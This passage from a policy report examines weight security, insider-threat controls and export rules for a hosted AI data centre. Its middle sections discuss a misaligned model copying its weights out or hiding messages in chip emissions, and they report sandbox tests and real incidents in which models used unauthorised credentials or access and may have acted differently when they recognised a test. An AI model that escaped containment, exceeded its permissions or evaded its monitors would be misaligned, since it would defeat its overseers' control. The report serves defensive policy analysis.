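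Each enclave must stay in one facility. Two enclaves may not connect over a network, and any transfer too large for the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training a single model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an unresolved problem. To spread one training run over data centres in different countries, a developer would have to change its methods or accept weaker protection.

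#### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large files, so they take a long time to steal over a low-bandwidth connection. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 8 bits. The file is then 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds to send, about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days, and the thief has to remain undetected throughout. Compression shortens the transfer, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a theft in which it cuts the time from months to days.

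Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an intruder who took over the software could remove a limit set there. A hardware limit holds even if nobody notices the attempt. The method works only if the model is much larger than the output it legitimately needs to send.

That condition is easier to meet in a research laboratory than in a data centre serving the public. At about 48 bits per English word, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for about 2,000 people receiving 10 words a second each. Serving 100,000 such people would take 48 megabits a second, and a thief using all of that capacity could send the terabyte in about 46 hours. Images and video would need far more capacity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were an extremely useful safeguard that would hinder legitimate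 users little, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm normal use.

#### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a chip prove to a remote party what it is and what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it measures the firmware it loads and signs the result with a protected key. The developer checks the signature and sends the weights only if the chip is genuine and its firmware is authorised. A US developer could use this to check a machine in another country without relying on the operator's word.

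Attestation works alongside confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted or isolated while the chip uses them, so that even the operator cannot read them. The operator may also be unable to see what customers do. Current products fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. That exclusion matters in hosted compute because the operator and the host state can both reach the hardware.

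Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The rankings suggest that much of this protection has not yet been built or widely adopted. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, though these are mainly testing and auditing rather than hardware.

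#### Physical protection

The building has to resist intruders and eavesdroppers. Under the SL5 Standard, the walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area form a continuous barrier, generally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Vetting those people falls under insider controls.

Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled spy can extract information from. Racks that hold the most sensitive models therefore need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Such features are hard to add to a finished building, so a host state has its best chance to require them when it grants the construction permit.

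### The standards a licence could cite

A host state will want to refer to a published standard, because it is unlikely to have the staff to write its own. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the most common security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It finds that they work well for ordinary data centres but that their designers did not have AI training in mind. It identifies six main gaps:

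- **Internal traffic:** Conventional security concentrates on data entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster, enormous volumes pass between the chips, where there are few places to inspect them.
- **Management systems:** An intruder who reaches the controllers that start, update and monitor the servers may be able to take over the whole cluster.
- **Hardware supply:** Few companies make the specialised parts, so buyers have little power to insist on better security.
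- **Checkpoints:** Developers save the model at intervals so that they can resume an interrupted training run. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do too little to protect it.
- **Detection and response:** Ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with so much data, and shutting down a cluster to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time.
- **Electromagnetic emissions:** Outside classified facilities, standards rarely require enough protection against eavesdropping.

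FAI recommends starting from an established set of controls and adding requirements for AI. Until those requirements exist, it says, developers and operators must either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise. A host state that asks only for a familiar security certificate may therefore get a well-run data centre with little special protection for saved copies of a frontier model.

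The US government has begun to fill the gap. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a joint project of NIST's computer-security staff and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management, and compares it with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. One difference is that the access zone, which connects users and outside networks, has to do much more in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer.

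The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, meant to prepare for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, so it will bind an operator only if a government or customer makes it a condition.

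The SL5 Standard is more demanding and more specific. Its first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This version mainly covers measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chip features, and leaves many others for later. The non-profit task force behind the standard wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

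One unresolved question for a host state is who would inspect the site. The SL5 Standard lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An independent inspector would give more assurance, but a US company might not want an inspector from the host government inside a facility designed to keep foreign governments out.

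Another drawback of the SL5 Standard for the example facility is that it describes a network for training and internal use, with no parts the public can reach. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. The facility's largest customer sells access to users in many countries and could not do so from such a network.

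RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running finished models at SL5. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and controls traffic with data diodes, which physically let data flow in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but it now says companies could build such a facility with proven technology. They would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

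None of these documents gives the host state a condition it could adopt unchanged for a commercial site with several customers. FAI examined training sites with a single owner and tenant, NIST has only a draft, and both SL5 designs assume far more isolation than a public service allows. For now, the host state could ask for measures from RAND's lower levels, require special protection for checkpoints and management systems, and reserve the right to raise the standard. It could also make sure the building can accommodate stronger protection later.

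### Thieves, escaping models and ordinary users

Security and safety require the same protection against outsiders who try to steal model weights. A government worried about losing a technological lead wants to prevent the theft, and so does one worried that the model could help someone make a pathogen. A secure enclave or a limit on outgoing data helps both, whatever the thief intends. A host state could take this part of its safety policy entirely from a good security standard.

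An attacker can sometimes get much of a model's value without its weights. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limits on how much one account can ask may slow distillation, but protecting the weights does not, because distillation needs only the model's outputs.

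Attackers can also steal know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind an advanced model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone could explain some of them in a brief conversation. Stealing these methods may help a rival build its own dangerous model, although the rival would still need the chips and data to train it.

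#### A model that copies itself out

A misaligned AI system might try to copy its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and say that defences against it "substantially overlap" with those against state attackers. The file is the same size whether a model or a spy sends it, so a physical limit on outgoing data slows both equally. Allowing only signed code to run also limits what either can do. The shielded racks help too, because an advanced model might be able to send a hidden message by varying its chips' electromagnetic emissions.

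Protecting weights from theft overlaps only partly with safety. A guard can keep a spy out of an enclave, but the model has to run inside it and send answers out. The developer may also use the model to write or review the code that controls the enclave. The model may then be able to weaken the protections around it, whereas a human spy would first have to gain access to that code.

An AI system can also do serious harm without taking its weights anywhere. It could sabotage research or attack other computers through a connection it has permission to use. DW reports that in 2026 an AI agent from a frontier laboratory broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's co-founder said the agent had acted autonomously. An outgoing connection too slow for a terabyte of weights might still be fast enough for such an attack.

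The first version of the SL5 Standard contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, though Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address it more directly. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. A host state that adopted the current SL5 Standard would gain some protection against a model that tries to escape, but nobody designed or tested the standard for that purpose.

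#### Harmful use without theft

Weight protection does not stop a customer from using a model harmfully through its normal interface. The user in the example who gets a closed model to help with a biological weapon never accesses the weights. RAND's SL3 measures include monitoring for malicious queries, which might occasionally catch such a user. But that monitoring is meant to detect attempts to steal the weights, and RAND places the misuse of legitimate access outside its scope.

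Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND says, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. However well the local start-up in the example protects its open-weight model, a criminal could download the same model elsewhere. If the start-up has trained its own version further, it may have commercial reasons to keep that version secret, and safety reasons too if the training added a dangerous ability.

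The decision that matters for safety is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish the model. RAND says that this choice should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the published model never learns certain skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this method as useful for open-weight models, but notes that developers make mistakes in selecting data and that the method is hard to apply at scale. It also describes fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard such models. A host state has no say over whether a developer on another continent publishes a model, and can set conditions only for the people who run it on chips within the state's borders.

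### What is known about real thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two accounts are compatible if a leak does not count as theft, but the distinction matters little for safety because the public obtained the weights.

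Other known breaches involved something besides weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers a reported intrusion whose details OpenAI had not confirmed at the time. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess the model's location. They could reportedly use the model, but Fortune does not report that they copied it. Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

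The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has taken place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. Criminals who published or sold a model would be easier to notice, so the public record is better evidence about leaks than about espionage.

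Little public information exists about how well companies protect their weights today. The speaker in *Security* notes that no company publishes its security level, and so can give only a personal estimate. RAND wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels, which match good industry practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies between companies, and that no standardised external audits check whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks. A host state cannot look up a facility's level of protection, so it would have to make disclosure or inspection a condition.

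### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence on weight protection favours the supplement view. Theft could undo every safeguard on a closed model at once, so a safety policy that left the weights unprotected would be badly incomplete. Security standards already address this danger in more detail than a host state's safety regulator could. But the public incidents so far mostly involve people who had some access or who learned from a model's outputs, and strong weight protection would have prevented few of them. It would also do nothing to make the start-up's open-weight model less dangerous.

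Defenders of the sufficiency view can reply that counting incidents understates the danger from theft, because one stolen model in the hands of a hostile state might cause more harm than thousands of cases of ordinary misuse, and the theft might remain secret for years. This risk is a good reason to spend heavily on security for the most capable closed models. But the argument would establish the sufficiency view only if ordinary misuse, malfunction and open-weight models contributed little to the total risk, and nothing in the evidence on theft supports that.

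The conflict view also has some support. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save outgoing capacity. Safety reviewers outside would then lose one source of evidence about why the model acted as it did. The same standard allows researchers to study the model's internal workings inside the enclave, so a company could let reviewers work there or keep the reasoning for them to read. But a security standard for weights leaves the company to decide whether to admit outside reviewers.

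## Insider-threat controls: staff, contractors and AI systems with access

An insider has a legitimate reason to be past the locked doors and isolated networks that protect model weights. Some insiders steal for money, some give in to pressure from an intelligence service, and some make careless mistakes. Insiders at the example facility include the operator's technicians and remote administrators, guards, electricians, the chip supplier's repair staff and the developer's own employees. They may also include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, often with their own passwords or other credentials.

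Operators rely on five main controls. Vetting means checking a person's history before granting them access. Least privilege means giving people only the access their job needs, so an electrician can open the power room but cannot log in to a server. Two-person approval requires two authorised people to agree to a sensitive action, such as copying a saved model. Logging keeps a record of who did what. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. For example, an administrator who can copy files should not also be able to delete the record that they were copied.

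Vetting predicts how someone will behave. The other four controls limit the damage if that prediction is wrong, which makes them more useful when an insider is hard to investigate properly, as foreign staff and AI systems can be.

### Who vets the local staff

The employer normally vets local staff under the host state's law. At the example facility, the employer is the operator or a contractor that supplies guards or repair crews. Host law determines which records an employer may see, how closely it may monitor people at work and whether it may reject someone because of nationality. In the European Union, an employer may process criminal records only under official control or where the law specifically allows it. A US developer can demand stricter checks in its contract, and the US government can demand them in an export licence, but the operator can carry them out locally only as far as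 host law permits.

Local vetting is weakest against the host state. The host government keeps the police records and decides what goes into them, so a technician who works for its intelligence service will probably pass. A developer worried about this will get more protection from least privilege and two-person approval, ideally with one approver in another country.

A developer's duty to vet may also fail to cover the hosting operator's technicians. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, commits signatory developers to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. But the stated aim is to stop insiders from gaining "work-related access with the Signatory", and the operator's technicians do not work for the developer. To be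 sure of covering them, the developer would have to write the checks into its hosting contract, and the operator would have to require the same of its subcontractors. A host state can close the gap by placing the duty directly on the operator.

### The EU Code's four measures

The Code's four insider-threat measures expressly cover theft or sabotage "carried out by models" as well as by people.

| Measure | Stated aim | Origin |
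|---|---|---|
| Background checks on employees and contractors | Keep insider threats away from the weights | Ordinary security practice |
| Training in how to recognise and report insider threats | Make staff aware of the risk | Ordinary security practice |
| Sandboxes around models | Make it harder for a model to copy itself out | An ordinary technique with a purpose added for safety |
| Checks on training data for signs of tampering | Reduce sabotage of a model's training and use | Ordinary integrity checking, extended to AI for both aims |

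A sandbox is a confined computing environment, such as a virtual machine, in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the system. Security engineers have long used sandboxes for code they do not trust. Under the Code, a developer puts its own product in one, which is new. This measure addresses loss of control, one of the four serious risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, and would be unnecessary if spies were the only concern.

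Checks on training data serve security and safety equally. A spy could plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal, and so could a misaligned AI system that the developer uses to write or select training data. The checks will miss some tampering, and the SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) describes reliable detection of malicious data as an unsolved research problem. It proposes keeping all outside data in a separate staging area until the data passes automated screening, and having people review what the screening flags.

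Other parts of the Code also limit insiders. Signatories give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and review those permissions at least every six months. They limit data centre entry to staff who need it, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. Because the permission review covers software, it could also catch an AI agent that has kept access it no longer needs.

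The background checks could get in the way of safety testing. The Code generally requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, but makes that access subject to the checks. The checks are sensible, since an evaluator may work with a version of the model that has few safeguards, but they also give the developer a say over who examines its model. A host state that wanted outside testing could set the standard and deadline for the checks itself.

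The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under its rules for the most capable models. The Code does not bind the operator, even if the operator uses AI agents to run the whole site.

### Workforce controls in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) has much more detailed rules for people. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), from ordinary office access to custody of the weights.

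| Level | Checks on the employee | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form; closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also to follow two-person approval rules and give notice of travel |
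| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The background form follows the US government's security clearance form, but the company can fill the gaps only from sources that private employers may lawfully consult. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and sooner if someone changes role or monitoring raises a concern. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least one of them must take part in any two-person approval involving the weights.

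These rules would be expensive at a hosted site. If the protected area needed two SenL-5 staff around the clock, the site would have to fill 336 staff-hours a week, which takes at least nine full-time employees before counting holidays and illness. A middle-sized country may have few qualified people who are willing to be monitored so closely.

Some rules, such as the requirement to report foreign contacts, also become ambiguous abroad. A US employee can follow this rule without much difficulty. But if "foreign" means non-American, a technician born in the host state would have to report almost every friend and relative. If it means foreign to the host state, the technician need not report a meeting with the local intelligence service, which may be the contact the developer most wants to know about.

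Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5. They suggest companies may need a government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. At a hosted site, it is unclear which government that should be. US investigators have no authority to question residents of another country, and vetting by the host state would let its agencies influence who gets near the weights. The SL5 Standard covers personnel far more thoroughly than the Code does, but a host state that adopted it would still have to agree with the home state on which government should help with vetting.

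### AI agents as insiders

Access makes someone an insider. An AI agent whose credentials let it change the same systems as a human administrator can do the same damage, so the operator should apply the same controls to both. This holds even if the agent has no intentions of its own, because it can misread an instruction, or an attacker can manipulate it through a document it reads.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive argues that companies should manage AI models with the controls they have used on powerful insiders for decades: verified identities, limited privileges, activity logs and containment (Nadella, 2026). Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, he argues, but nobody can reliably trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and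 let them take important actions, and they remain responsible for the results whatever the model's developer has promised.

The most important step in Nadella's proposal is to put the controls outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. A separate system should therefore control what the model can access and do, and should keep tamper-proof records that people can read. No model should check its own work, and although Nadella favours using models to test one another, he warns that this can end with one opaque system monitoring another.

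He deliberately sets aside the problem of giving models the right goals. This makes the proposal attractive to a host state, which can inspect an operator's permissions and logs more easily than a model's goals. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells cloud services and security software to companies that would have to adopt such controls.

Least privilege applies to AI agents much as it does to human insiders, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it cannot reach. Logging may work better on agents than on people, because an operator can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy. However, the logs may be too large for people to read. Separation of duties also applies to agents, provided they cannot edit their own logs or grant themselves permissions.

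Other controls work less well on AI agents. An agent has no criminal record or former employer to check, and the threat of dismissal or prison is unlikely to deter it. Two-person approval relies on two people seldom sharing the same fault, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason. The frontier developer in the example could run more than 2,000 copies of its model at the facility, and any bad tendency in the model would be present in all of them. A host state could require at least one human approver for any action that affects the weights, the logs or the site's security settings.

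An agent's skills may also exceed those of any employee. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a company test, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Business customers can have the model scan their code and monitor changes to it. An operator would benefit a good deal, but would also be showing its defences in detail to a model that is very good at finding flaws.

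Stopping an agent requires a different rule from copying a model's weights. An operator can require two people to approve a copy but let one person stop the agent. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any point in a task. Two-person approval would slow that person down, and NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of such delays when public safety may demand an immediate response.

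#### What the sandbox tests show

The nearest equivalent to vetting an AI agent is testing it. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports a rate of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, had a rate of 3.3%, and its difference from Mythos 5.2 may be due to chance.

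The fall from 39% to 3.1% is roughly thirteenfold, too large to dismiss as noise if the conditions were the same. It is good evidence that a developer can make this behaviour much rarer from one model to the next. The result probably also matters for Fable 5.2, which is open to all users, whereas Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations and some business customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Fable.

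The test does not show how often an agent would exceed its permissions in a real data centre, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and most real tasks may offer no such opening. But an operator might give agents thousands of tasks a day, so even a much lower rate could produce regular violations. If 1 task in 100 offered an opening and the agent took 3.1% of them, 10,000 tasks would lead to about three violations, and an employee who committed that many would soon lose access.

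The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised a test. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a separate set of Anthropic's behavioural audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, a review of the model's internal workings linked a concrete choice to the model's belief that it was being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more liberties if it concludes that nothing is at stake, so the sandbox rate could be too low or too high as a guide to ordinary use.

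Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and reached the internet because an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions.

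Anthropic attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment could have prevented the first three incidents, but it would not have corrected the models' willingness to do harm, which mattered most in the UK test, where internet access was part of the design. Security controls will therefore give real protection to a host state that treats agents as insiders, but the state will also need evidence from the developer about how each model behaves when a control fails.

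### When reporting a danger looks like betrayal

Security and safety can conflict when an employee discloses a danger, because an insider-threat programme looks for people who might reveal secrets and a safety regulator may depend on someone doing so. The general NIST guidance that underlies the SL5 Standard cites evidence that patterns of "disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, and suggests using these signs to focus monitoring.

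An engineer who keeps objecting to the release of an unsafe model could show both signs. If she collects documents to support her case, the logs may look like preparation for theft. Colleagues trained to report insider threats might report her. Under the SL5 Standard, warning signs can lead the company to suspend her access, which would also cut her off from the evidence. All of this could happen without any manager meaning to silence her. NIST wants lawyers involved, mainly to keep monitoring lawful and protect privacy, but lawful monitoring can still discourage people from speaking up.

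Insider-threat controls can also help an employee who reports a safety problem. Logs that managers cannot alter may prove her right, and two-person approval makes it harder for one executive to remove a safeguard in secret. The conflict between these controls and safety reporting comes from how the company treats disclosure, so a legal exception for safety reports can fix much of it without weakening protection against spies.

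California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for making certain reports, and from using contracts or policies to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

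These protections are unlikely to reach an operator's employees abroad. A company that only runs data centres falls outside the law. Even at one that also trains frontier models, a technician or guard would rarely have the safety role that the law requires. Californian courts also presume that state laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature intended them to. The law does not protect disclosures to the regulator of the country where the model runs, so a developer's own safety staff could take a risk by warning it.

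EU law protects a wider group: its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and people who work for subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that Act. The European Commission's Code leaves those duties intact. The Code's drafters still considered the protection too limited and asked the European AI Office to set up a dedicated channel with anonymous communication, which the office opened in November 2025. The directive would be of little use to a technician in a host state outside the EU unless the report concerned a breach of EU law, and even then a local employer might be beyond the reach of European courts.

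A host state that wants warnings from local staff therefore has to protect those staff itself. The operator's licence could require that no confidentiality agreement or insider-threat programme stop people from reporting serious danger to a named authority in good faith, or punish them for doing so. The condition should cover contractors, who do much of the work on site. Protecting only reports made to one authority with secure premises and cleared staff would address the reasonable worry that a spy might pose as a whistleblower.

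The home state would have to agree to part of this. If developers adopt the classified contracts that Thiergart and colleagues suggest, US secrecy law could make it a crime for an employee to tell the host state's authority the details of a danger. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what staff may disclose and to whom, because an employee who discovers a fault cannot wait for them to negotiate.

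## Customer identity checks: whether knowing the customer reveals a dangerous use

Locks and staff vetting stop thieves and insiders, but not a customer who means harm, because that customer has paid for access. The operator can first refuse such a customer at sign-up, when it carries out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. These checks can go to three depths.

| Depth | Question | Usual evidence | What it can miss |
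|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does this customer exist, and is it who it claims to be? | Company registration, address, payment details | A real company acting for someone else |
| Ownership | Who controls it, up to the ultimate parent? | Share registers, group accounts, declarations by the owners | Hidden owners; funders and clients who own nothing |
| Intended use | What will it run, on what data and for whom? | A written declaration, technical plans, references | A customer who lies or later changes its plans |

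Since 2018, US banks opening business accounts have had to verify the company, identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, and find out what the account is for. A bank can later compare the stated purpose with the payments it handles. A hosted compute operator sees much less of what its customers compute, so it depends more on what they tell it at the start.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

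In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own them, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The main targets were hackers who rent American servers under false names, so the checks would have applied to a customer from Norway as well as one from China.

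The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and none appears to have been issued since. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty, but not the January 2021 order that had called for the identity checks.

US policy turned instead to the chips and to customers with ties to particular countries. In May 2025 BIS issued two pieces of guidance. One listed red flags that a buyer may divert chips to a forbidden destination. One red flag was a data centre being unable to show that it had the power and cooling to run the chips. The guidance advised closer scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. That is enough to run roughly 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

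The other document warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew both that an operator would use the chips to train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few suppliers would ever have learned what the models were for.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China made customer checks a condition of getting a licence. BIS (2026) agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must verify KYC procedures, physical security and limits on transferring model weights. The list of remote users that the exporter gives BIS also includes companies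 whose ultimate parent is in one of the eight listed places, such as China or Russia. The list therefore takes account of who owns a user, but it does not show what the user is doing.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence requirement dating from 2023 follows a company's headquarters wherever the company operates. As *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains, a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence to receive advanced chips even if it is outside China. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction, Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

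The same subsidiary could still rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency was mapping in August how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented such chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap. The rule on remote access followed three months later.

### The remote-access rule step by step

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. For an operator or chip seller, it works as follows:

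1. **The licence requirement.** Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies a significant volume of computing power. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing.
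2. **The customers.** The rule concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea. The access may be direct or indirect, and the computing power may go "to or for" such a company, so renting through a reseller or front company does not avoid the requirement.
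3. **The threshold.** A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.
4. **Linked data centres.** The total can include several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
5. **Ownership checks.** Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are and whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls them, even through other companies.
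6. **The exemption.** No licence is necessary for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security.
7. **The deadline.** The 90 days that the rule gives data centres already serving such companies above the threshold end on February 17, 2027.

BIS reviews applications case by case. It also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A host state therefore has a reason to check who rents its chips even if it has no safety policy.

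The rule has a large geographical gap because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad, not to deliveries within the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required US cloud companies to identify such customers.

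Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on what a customer does with the chips, so an operator relying on it has to find out what the customer runs. This is difficult because an online retailer can train a recommender system one day and a language model the next on the same hardware. A declaration signed at the start of the contract would be weak evidence of what the customer runs later.

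### What 760 chips can do

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, slightly below the round figure of 16,000 used for the example facility. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

AI training often uses 16-bit numbers, so 12 million TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the theoretical maximum is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

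7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a fortieth of California's 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the total, which would still be below both thresholds. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of chips. It assumes that the customer is the only one at the site with ties to the listed countries.

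| H100 chips | TPP | Operations in 90 days | Licence if the customer's headquarters are in China | Licence if they are in a country not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (one running copy of a 1-terabyte model) | 0.2 million | 4 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 300 | 4.7 million | 9 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 760 | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 3,300 | 52 million | 1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 35,000 (the whole example facility) | 553 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

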